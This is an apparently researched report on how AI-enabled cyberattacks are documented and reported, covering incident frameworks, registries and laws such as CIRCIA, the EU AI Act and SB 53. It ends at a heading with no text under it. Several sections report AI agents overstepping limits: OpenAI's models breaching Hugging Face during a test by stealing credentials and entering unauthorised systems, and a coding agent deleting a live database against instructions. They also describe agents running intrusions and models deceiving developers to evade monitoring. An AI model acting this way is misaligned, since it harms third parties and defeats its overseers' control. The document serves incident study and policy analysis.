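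### Evidence from the attacker's own server

By late 2026, investigators had better evidence for some attacks. On 1 December, Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered. The attacker also planted remote-control files on three more servers within 13 minutes, and changed accounts, tools or routes whenever something failed.

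The compromised machines were communicating with an outside address, where Microsoft found the control panel of CyberStrikeAI, a tool that uses AI agents for authorised security testing. Microsoft could therefore connect the intrusion to an AI tool without help from the company whose model the tool used. The same approach would work if the attacker were running an open model.

Microsoft said that the panel linked the operation to a copy of CyberStrikeAI under the attacker's control, but did not show how the attacker performed each action or how the operator and the AI divided the work. Anthropic had treated a similar kind of evidence, the speed of the campaign, as proof of an autonomous model. Anthropic also had the prompts, so it may have been justified in drawing a stronger conclusion, but Microsoft's wording is a better example for anyone who doesn't have them.

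More complete evidence from an attacker's server can show the division of work. In October, Trend Micro's business security division, TrendAI, analysed three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. They held tools, target lists, logs and command histories. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how differently the attackers used AI:

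| Attack | AI's role | What TrendAI found |
|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI operation, October 2026 | 44 agents handled the workflow from finding weaknesses to writing reports | Reports in an identical format for at least 19 organisations |
| Campaign of 24 days, August and September 2026 | An LLM helped a person to plan and develop tools | Signs of human leadership throughout |
| At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 | AI helped to write the operator's tools and scripts | An experienced operator with established working habits |

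A yes-or-no field would record all three the same way, as "AI-enabled". TrendAI could distinguish them without knowing which models the attackers used. It also thought that AI had mainly increased how much work attackers could do, and that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". An AI can therefore run nearly all of an attack without introducing a new kind of attack.

### Hugging Face and the question of who attacked

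There was hardly any dispute over how much of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was done by AI, though it is harder to say who the attacker was. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end", and OpenAI's later admission that its own models were responsible supported this.

Establishing what is known about the attack required records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, after the disclosure, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked the company to revoke Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own models. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

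The models could be considered the attackers. OpenAI said the models worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test. No person chose the target or approved the steps, whereas people did both in the GTG-1002 campaign.

It is also reasonable to name OpenAI, because it set the goal, reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, and ran the test without the filters it uses in its public products. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June to suspicious activity by agents moving through its network. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

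There may have been no attacker in the usual sense, because nobody wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a potentially destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. That suggests some caution about damage, but the agent still stole credentials and entered systems it had no permission to use.

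On 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward, an entry in the OECD's monitor correctly named an autonomous AI agent as the cause of the breach (*Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, 2026). Readers that day would probably have assumed that a criminal or a government was behind the agent. A record could avoid this by having separate fields for what carried out the actions, who operated it, and what the operator intended. On 20 July, the last two would have been "unknown".

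A count of actions would be a poor measure of the AI's contribution here, as in the Mexican breach. The agent took about 17,600 actions, but Fortune reports that most of them failed, so a person might have needed far fewer.

Both companies revised their descriptions of the incident as they learned more. For example, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are not a failure if they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew at the time. Readers can't see this in an incident database that copies only the first version.

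### Five questions for a record

Much of the disagreement in these cases arose because people used one label, such as "AI-powered" or "AI-driven", to answer several questions at once. A record should ask them separately:

| Case | Was AI used? | For what? | How autonomously? | Did it make a difference? | How is this known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Yes | Most stages, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data | People chose targets and approved major steps | Anthropic estimates that it replaced a team of about ten | Provider telemetry, mostly unpublished |
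| PromptLock | Yes, in a prototype | Writing scripts as the program ran | From fixed prompts, in a laboratory | No victim | Public samples and the makers' statement |
| The 2,272 ransomware attacks | Not established for individual attacks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Labels applied to whole groups |
| Internet provider intrusion | Very probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though the attack was fast | Attacker's control panel and traces on the victim's machines |
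| Hugging Face | Yes | The whole intrusion | The models chose the target and the steps | Yes, because no person had planned an intrusion | Victim's logs and OpenAI's records |

A record should give the evidence for each answer separately, unlike Miessler's tracker, which grades only the evidence that the attacker used AI.

If an investigator can't say whether the percentage of an attack attributed to AI counts time, commands or decisions, describing the steps that people approved would be more useful.

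Whether AI made a difference is the hardest question, because answering it requires comparing the attack with one that never happened. Investigators could estimate how many people or how much time the attacker would have needed without AI, as Klein did. They could also ask whether the AI supplied knowledge the attacker lacked, as Dragos concluded it had in the case of the Mexican water utility. The two methods can give different answers. AI might save an expert team weeks of work without letting it do anything new, or give a novice one piece of advice that makes the attack possible.

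In the clinic attack, even the provider's records would not show whether the attack would have failed without the agent. An attacker who writes the clerk's language well could have written a similar email in a few minutes, so AI would have made little difference, but one who barely speaks it might not have fooled the clerk without the agent.

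## The OECD and ETSI frameworks: designing a common record for AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of all kinds of AI incidents, including attacks, chatbots that encourage self-harm and cars that misread road signs. Their collections are hard to combine because each defines an incident differently and uses its own fields. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common set of fields. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned those fields into a technical specification in March 2026 and added a directory for finding collections. Both frameworks cover AI incidents in general, so anyone recording an AI-enabled attack has to use a form designed largely for AI systems that go wrong.

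### Three collections, three definitions

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from the public, and its editors group reports about the same event into one record. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds cases in news from reputable outlets. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) holds more than 2,200 incidents that the media have covered, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026).

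*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The last two columns below show how they apply to the invented clinic attack and to a version in which the clerk ignores the email.

| Collection | What counts | Clinic attack | Clerk ignores the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Yes, if someone alleges that AI was involved | Probably, as a near harm |
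| OECD monitor | An event in which AI leads to harm (an incident) or plausibly could (a hazard) | Incident | Hazard |
| AIAAIC | A sudden, publicly known event that amounts to a disruption, loss or crisis of some kind and does harm or might do so | Only if it becomes public | Probably not, because nothing was lost or disrupted |

The AI Incident Database accepts allegations, so it can list a case before anyone has proved that AI was involved. This helps with early warning, but such records need an evidence grade. AIAAIC's definition excludes incidents that the provider and victim don't disclose. All three definitions require someone to at least suspect that an AI system played a part, and the clinic has no reason to suspect this.

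The AI Incident Database also hosts several taxonomies, because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They include CSET's taxonomy of harms, MIT's taxonomies of causes and risks, and Goals, Methods and Failures, which covers what an AI system was for, the technology it used and why it failed. Coders using Goals, Methods and Failures mark each label "known" or "potential", which is a simple evidence grade. Nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database.

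Sidhu and colleagues think several taxonomies can usefully coexist, since one may explain why an incident happened and another what harm it did. They see competing definitions as a bigger problem because legal duties depend on them. That seems right, but incomplete labelling causes problems too. If coders have labelled only some of the records, a search for financial losses will miss those in the unlabelled records, and an apparent rise in losses may only mean that coders labelled more of the recent records.

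Outsiders have added further schemes. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) fitted all 133 of the incidents he sampled from the database into nine categories, with 61% under "Misuse". That category includes both deepfakes and prompt injection, so it mixes attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems. Categories this broad can fit almost any incident, and Huwyler, the sole author, doesn't report testing whether a second coder would assign incidents to the same categories.

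### The OECD's 29 fields

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should agree on common fields before they build reporting systems, because aligning the systems afterwards would be costly.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be any of the following:

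- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The words "use" and "indirectly" bring AI-enabled attacks into the definition. In the clinic attack, the agent worked as intended, but the attacker's use of it indirectly led to a violation of patients' privacy.

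Perset and colleagues gathered 88 candidate fields from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 they considered essential. Three of the four sources are the OECD's own, and none comes from cybersecurity. This may be why the final list has a field for the AI system's licence terms but none for the attacker, the techniques or the indicators.

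Seven of the 29 fields are required:

| Required field | Entry for the clinic attack | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI-written email leads to theft of patient records | The clinic doesn't know that AI wrote the email |
| Description | The events of 2 and 4 March | Techniques have to go into free text |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Overreliance and intentional misuse | The same answer covers a doctor who trusts an AI's wrong advice |
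| Submitter | The clinic or the AI provider | Each knows a different part |
| Supporting material | The email, the login record or the account history | No grade for how well it supports the claim about AI |
| Severity | Incident or serious incident | Two submitters could choose differently |
| Harm type | Human or fundamental rights | No separate type for stolen data |

For AI-enabled attacks, the most important field is the one that records the AI's relation to the incident, but its options suit these attacks poorly. One option, "overreliance and intentional misuse", combines careless users and attackers, so a count of those answers can't separate the two groups. The options also omit "unknown", which VERIS accepts for all of its main parts, so a clinic that suspected AI was involved but wasn't sure would have to explain this under "other".

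The optional fields could hold much more about the clinic attack, including the number of people affected and the AI's task ("content generation"). One field records the AI system's highest level of autonomy, on a four-level scale from supporting a human to acting with no human in the loop. But an agent that chose one step on its own could get the same rating as one that ran a whole break-in.

A valid report can omit the date, the country and the name of the AI system. Perset and colleagues kept the list of required details short to make reporting easier, and national authorities can require more. A short list is sensible for a system that accepts reports from anyone, but the missing details make it much harder to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

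### What ETSI found before it wrote the specification

ETSI calls its version the AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE). In August 2025, ETSI informed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, of the project (ITU, *LS/i on new work item in ETSI TC SAI*, 2025).

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) cites two findings from its drafting as reasons for a flexible design. The first is a basic split between the information people need for AI safety and for AI security. The second is that there are three communities of users: third parties that collect incidents, governments that run their own repositories, and companies with AI products that deal with vulnerabilities and security. Victims of AI-enabled attacks don't belong to any of these communities. The clinic could report to one of them, but victims' needs don't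 seem to have shaped the list.

AI-enabled attacks don't fit clearly into either safety or security. The US standards agency NIST plans one workstream for attacks on AI and another for AI misuse and malfunction, according to its *AI Incident Management*. Only the first focuses on cybersecurity, but the clinic attack would belong in the second.

In slides for NIST, Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, instead classes misuse as a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to carry out the request. By that test, the clinic attack is a security incident if the provider's safeguards should have stopped the agent from writing the email. If the attacker ran an open model with no safeguards, the attack is only misuse, even though the clinic loses the same records.

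### A directory and a container

Part 1 is a directory. Each record describes a place to find information about AI incidents, not an incident. The five required fields are the version of the specification, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. Two optional fields cover access restrictions and any other details. A group of hospitals could announce its collection like this:

```json
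{
  "AICIEversion": "1.0.1",
  "AICIEresourcetype": "repository",
  "AICIEresourcename": "Hospital group's AI incident reports",
  "AICIEresourceaddress": "(link to the collection)",
  "AICIEresourcecontact": "(email address of the security team)",
  "AICIEresourceaccess": "Members only"
}
```

The resource can also be a technical specification, more information about incidents, or another directory. When one directory lists another, software can fetch the second and follow its entries, so nobody has to maintain a master copy. ETSI describes the aim as "connective tissue for sharing". Someone who finds the hospitals' collection still needs permission to open it and software that can read its format.

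ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) provides a common format, which ETSI calls a container. The container uses the OECD's 29 fields and adds one for the version of the specification. The required fields are the OECD's seven plus the version, so the container has the same strengths and weaknesses as the OECD's framework for the clinic attack.

ETSI also introduced some errors. Its list of severity levels includes "incident" twice and omits the OECD's "disaster". Its list of AI tasks omits "content generation", the correct entry for the clinic email. The written specification lets submitters enter their own task, but the schema, which defines the format for software, allows only the listed tasks.

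The schema is also missing commas and quotation marks, and has "tbd" in place of two web addresses, so software can't use it as printed. These mistakes are easy to fix, but if two companies fix them differently, their records may not be compatible.

Both parts mention a third, called the "Security Container". It would be the natural place to record techniques and indicators, perhaps through links to STIX objects. ETSI's *TC SAI*, the responsible committee's page, includes Parts 1 and 2 but not Part 3 in a short selection of its standards.

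The OECD framework is also being developed into an international standard. Garris, who edits the draft, explains in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that in spring 2025 the OECD asked a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC to take it on. Garris reports that the draft has 36 fields and is meant to stay compatible with the OECD framework. It does not cover who must report incidents, to whom or when.

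| Document | Status | Fields | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Published in February 2025 | 29 | 7 |
| ETSI Part 1, directory | Published in March 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| ETSI Part 2, common container | Published in March 2026 | 30 | 8 |
| ETSI Part 3, security container | Listed as a part of the series, with publication unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Working draft, with a target date of October 2027 | 36 in the draft | Not settled |

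ISO lists its standard as under development. The draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses, whereas the OECD and ETSI definitions cover only harm that has happened. Two countries could therefore use nearly identical forms and still publish incident counts that aren't comparable.

### CVE, GCVE and the case for many registries

ETSI modelled its directory on Global CVE (GCVE), a decentralised alternative to the CVE system for numbering software flaws. MITRE runs CVE with US government funding and lets hundreds of software makers and other organisations assign numbers under common rules. A company that sees CVE-2025-32711 in two warnings knows that both concern the same flaw, EchoLeak.

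This system depended on one contract. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding would expire the next day, and CISA extended the contract at the last moment. CIRCL, the Luxembourg centre that leads the development of MISP, launched GCVE that spring. Under GCVE, each participating organisation gets its own number, issues identifiers that include it, and publishes its own records, so the others can carry on if one closes. The existing CVE system has the number 0, so EchoLeak becomes GCVE-0-2025-32711.

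ETSI describes GCVE as both "newly emerged" and "well-established". GCVE was less than a year old when ETSI published Part 1, so there was little evidence of how well the design works at scale.

ETSI also left out something important from what it copied. Part 1 defines an identifier for AI incidents, but neither part has a field for one. Suppose the AI provider reports the clinic attack to an industry collection as "Account banned for phishing", and the clinic reports it to a health ministry as "Patient records stolen". If both fill in only the required fields, their reports may have no date, country or AI system in common. Anyone who combined the two collections would probably count the attack twice.

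Editors of a central registry can merge such reports, give the event one number, and correct the record in one place. On 20 July 2026, records of the Hugging Face intrusion could not include the name of the agent's operator. A central registry could have added OpenAI's name the next day, whereas linked registries might have kept outdated copies indefinitely.

But central editors have to settle questions that may not have one right answer, such as whether the attacker was OpenAI or its models. Separate records, each with a named publisher, preserve the disagreement. They also let organisations keep sensitive evidence on their own servers. An AI provider might refuse to send customers' prompts to a central registry but agree to list a restricted collection in a directory.

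The two approaches could be combined. Providers, victims and governments could keep their own records, while a small shared service gave each event a number and published a list of the records about it. Because the service wouldn't need to hold prompts or patient data, other organisations could keep copies of the list and take over if the service lost its funding.

### The Agent Incident Registry

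Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) took almost the opposite approach to ETSI's in *The Agent Incident Registry*, building one central collection with editors, strict admission rules and required fields on how an AI agent failed. The collection holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

The researchers gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. About one in five (115) were duplicates, which suggests how much adding up the entries in several collections can overstate the number of events. The researchers required each record to have a source they could open and a quotation supporting the claim, and they set aside 52 leads that had no such source.

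Coders must record the agent's role, how independently it acted, which tools it could use, how the event began and whether any safeguards worked, or enter "unknown" if the source doesn't contain the answer. They also separate actual harm from demonstrations. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything, so the incident counts as actual harm. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented any harm to customers.

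This distinction affects the totals a great deal:

| How the event became public | Records | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Actual harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that share depends mostly on how many demonstrations researchers published. If they had published twice as many, the percentage would have fallen even though agents were no safer. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

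Coders can't always find the evidence to fill a required field. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed, and the tool access field is "unknown" in every record. Entering "unknown" is still better than leaving the field blank, because a blank could also mean that the coder never looked.

Central editing also doesn't settle every question about who acted. Kumar and colleagues marked the agent's role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked them, so the registry has no measure of how often independent coders would agree. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

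The clinic attack might not qualify for the registry, because a record must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, and the attacker's agent only wrote an email. The registry's strongest fields concern how an agent failed, but this agent did what its user wanted. The registry would suit the Hugging Face intrusion much better.

### Near misses and repeat events

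Even with a common form and a central registry, people must still decide what to count. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a near miss should count as an incident and where the boundary between the two lies. They also ask when one incident ends and another begins, whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model causes across many people or deployments.

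Suppose the attacker in the clinic example has the agent email 500 clinics. Filters block 300 of the messages, 199 clerks ignore theirs, and one gives away a password.

| Counting rule | Incidents | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| One record for the whole campaign | 1 | Not counted separately |
| One record per clinic, with near misses kept apart | 1 | 499 |
| One record per clinic, with near misses counted as incidents | 500 | Included in the 500 |

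The Agent Incident Registry uses the first rule for campaigns. The OECD's definition could support either the first or the second rule, because it includes a "series of events" as an incident. The ISO draft's definition would allow the third rule.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. But methods from those industries may not transfer easily to attacks. Near collisions between aircraft are rare and unintended, whereas an attacker wants every attempt to succeed. Every failed attack is therefore arguably a near miss, and reports of ignored phishing emails would soon swamp any registry. A workable rule might cover only failed attempts in which the AI did something new or all but one of the defences failed.

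A single campaign record for the 500 emails could give the numbers of messages written, clinics targeted and breaches confirmed. Readers could then apply whichever counting rule they needed. The provider could supply the first figure and perhaps the second, but for the third it would need to hear from the one clinic that lost its records.

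## Reporting laws: what attack victims and AI developers must tell governments

A common form is useful only if people fill it in, and most schemes for recording AI-enabled attacks rely on voluntary reports. Cybersecurity laws, however, require victims to report break-ins, and newer AI laws require developers to report certain harms involving their models. In the clinic attack, the clinic would have to report the stolen records but wouldn't know that AI was involved. The AI provider would know, but it would probably have no duty to report the attack.

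### CIRCIA and its missing rule

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Until then, the government had mostly relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to the SolarWinds attack, in which spies entered government networks through a software update, and the Colonial Pipeline attack, in which ransomware stopped a major fuel supply.

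CIRCIA applies to organisations that run essential services such as power, water and hospitals. They will have to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left it to CISA to define which organisations and incidents qualify, so the duty doesn't begin until CISA's rule takes effect.

CISA published a proposed CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final one. Many comments asked for a narrower scope, less work and a closer fit with other federal rules, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security also disrupted the schedule. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November. Major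 federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so in early December CIRCIA did not yet require anyone to report. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Victims have other reporting duties. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must report an incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A US clinic that loses 40,000 patient records must notify the patients and the federal health department within 60 days under HIPAA, the health privacy law. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) advises healthcare organisations to plan for both the HIPAA and CIRCIA deadlines. The clinic might need to plan only for HIPAA's, because CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA covered hospitals with at least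 100 beds but left out most small organisations.

### What CISA's new form asks

On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a revised online incident form, which most organisations can use voluntarily. It asks victims to identify the type of incident, such as malware, deception, hacking or an insider threat, and to describe what they observed in ATT&CK terms. Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, explains that consistent terms should help CISA recognise when one attacker has hit several organisations.

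This is a sensible use of ATT&CK, but CISA may find fewer connections than it hopes. Virkud and colleagues found that professional security vendors often labelled the same behaviour as different techniques, and less specialised users, such as a clinic's office manager, are unlikely to be more consistent. CISA estimates that the form takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. That seems optimistic for anyone who has to learn ATT&CK first, though people who sign in can save a draft and return to it.

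Neither Mascellino nor Pogorelec mentions a question about whether the attacker used AI. A victim could record AI use with ATT&CK's codes for AI tools and services, but few would have evidence of it.

Adding the question "Did the attacker use AI?" would therefore produce many guesses. CISA would probably learn more by asking about things victims can see, such as how many minutes passed between the first login and the first theft, or whether the attacker quickly rewrote commands that failed. The FBI lists similar behaviour among the signs of an AI agent. Analysts could then compare reports to look for AI use, perhaps with help from providers.

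CISA has not said whether it will use this form for compulsory reports under CIRCIA.

### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act places its strictest rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power grids. Under Article 73, the company that provides such a system must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Sidhu and colleagues give the definition and the deadlines. An incident is serious if the AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

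| Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |
| Breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but most kinds of harm must be more serious to qualify, and near misses don't count. A company can send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which makes a two-day deadline more realistic.

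Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, for many systems until as late as December 2027. Without those rules, Article 73 would cover few systems, so there may be no reports under it in December 2026.

Article 55 separately covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice for these developers sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

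The duty to report on general-purpose models is more relevant to AI-enabled attacks, because attackers mostly use general chatbots and coding agents rather than specialized software such as tools that screen job applicants.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the largest, or "frontier", models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

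- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind doesn't require any harm, so SB 53 covers some events that the EU definition leaves out. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

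The injury requirement for stolen weights is harder to defend. This part of the definition does not require a report if a thief copies a frontier model's weights but nobody has been hurt yet. Other developers and the government would still want to know about the theft, since the thief could then run the model without safeguards or provider telemetry.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The routes it lists include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An outside attacker's use of a model can therefore count, but only if the attack is on that scale and the model ran it largely alone.

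New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition. Lawmakers dropped an earlier version that tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report to the state.

The position in early December 2026 was therefore as follows:

| Duty | Who must report | To whom | By when | In force? |
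|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Operators of essential services that CISA's rule covers | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Doubtful, because of the proposed postponement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
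| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |

### Two attacks under the same laws

The table below shows how these duties would apply to the clinic attack and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign if all of them were in force and every law covered the places where the attacks happened. In the GTG-1002 campaign, operators used Claude agents against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

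| Duty | Clinic attack | Espionage campaign | Does an outside attacker's use of a model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | The clinic reports to patients and the health department within 60 days | No report, unless a victim lost patient records | Makes no difference |
| CIRCIA | The clinic reports to CISA within 72 hours, if the rule covers it | Each breached organisation that the rule covers reports to CISA within 72 hours | Makes no difference |
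| EU, Article 73 | Nobody reports, because the agent isn't a high-risk system | Nobody reports, for the same reason | Only if the attacker used a high-risk system |
| EU, Article 55 | The AI provider might have to report to the AI Office, if the theft counts as a breach of fundamental rights obligations | Anthropic might have to report to the AI Office, depending on the harm | Probably, because the harm can be indirect |
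| SB 53 | Nobody reports | Nobody reports | Only in a catastrophe |
| RAISE Act | Nobody reports | Nobody reports | Only in a catastrophe |

The espionage campaign does not meet SB 53's definition in two ways. Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale, and people approved the major steps, so the model arguably had meaningful human oversight. An attacker who approves each theft could therefore keep even a very damaging campaign outside the part of the definition that requires a lack of such oversight.

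In the table, only victims have clear reporting duties, and those duties depend on the damage, not on how the attacker caused it. The AI provider knows which of its customers asked for the email, but the American laws don't require it to report an ordinary crime. Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 voluntarily, and another company could have banned the accounts without disclosing the attack.

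Article 55 might fill part of this gap in Europe. Its wording covers indirect harm, and the theft of a medical record is a serious privacy matter. But a developer could reasonably argue that no "incident" occurs when a model writes an email at a customer's request. Even a developer willing to report would need to learn that the email led to a theft, and the clinic has no reason to tell the developer because it doesn't know the developer's model was involved.

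Providers also fail to notice some problems in their own services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were service faults, and a malicious email that looks like office correspondence may well be harder to spot.

A law could instead base the provider's duty on what the provider sees, for example by requiring a report whenever it bans an account for attacking an identifiable organisation, whether or not the attack succeeded. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned over a year, or about 16 a week. It banned others too, but an agency could probably read reports arriving at roughly that rate. Some reports would be mistaken, however, and reporting would give the government parts of private conversations. Attacks by people who run open models would still go unreported.

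The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face raises a different problem, because OpenAI's own models carried it out. SB 53 was in force by then, and its clause on loss of control wouldn't apply because no deaths or injuries were reported, but its clause on deception might. That clause excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and the models escaped during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the escape involved deceiving the company and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and competent lawyers could easily disagree. A state would surely want to hear about an escaped model that breaks into another company's systems, and a clearer law would explicitly list this as a reportable incident.

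### Healey's argument for starting from purposes

Jason Healey of Columbia University, a founding member of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) that governments write reporting rules in the wrong order and must first decide what they need the information for. A report should help someone take a particular action or decision, and that purpose should determine the deadline and the questions on the form. Healey expects governments' attempts to harmonise the rules to fail until they work this out.

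Healey and Dab (2024), in *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations*, point out that when ransomware disrupted Colonial Pipeline, the government needed to know immediately to judge the danger to the public. Information for insurers, or for studies of which security measures work, can arrive over weeks or months. CIRCIA sets the same 72-hour deadline for urgent and non-urgent purposes.

Some reporting deadlines are based more on habit than on need. The SEC could have chosen any deadline but adopted the four days it already used for other important company news. State deadlines for reporting stolen health data range from one day to 90, although the states all share the broad aim of protecting their residents.

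Applied to AI-enabled attacks, Healey's reasoning might lead to something like this:

| Purpose | When the report is needed | What it should contain about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other targets and close the attacker's account | Hours | The attacker's server, signs of an agent, and the model if known |
| Judge the danger to essential services | Hours to days | Little, because the damage matters more |
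| Improve the safeguards on models | Weeks | The prompts, and how the attacker got past the safeguards |
| Count AI-enabled attacks | Months | Who chose and carried out each step, with an evidence grade |

The first row is a problem for CIRCIA, which gives victims 72 hours to report. In the Argentine case, an agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. An attacker working at that pace could get into 48 organisations, one after another, before the first report was due. A report within 72 hours can still help defenders against a campaign that lasts for weeks. For faster attacks, victims and providers would have to exchange warnings directly, which the 2015 information-sharing Act encourages but doesn't require.

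The last two rows need information that victims rarely have. A government that wanted to improve models' safeguards would learn very little from a better victim form, so it would have to ask the AI companies. Governments can see this easily if they start from the purpose of reporting, which is a good reason to take Healey's advice before writing more forms.

But four purposes with four deadlines could mean four reports about one attack, and victims already complain about having to file multiple reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Cyber Incident Reporting* separates a brief early warning from a fuller report and from the sharing of threat data. Staged reporting would probably work for AI-enabled attacks too. A victim could send the attacker's addresses on the first day and wait to report any use of AI until an investigator has looked into it.

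### The case for compulsion

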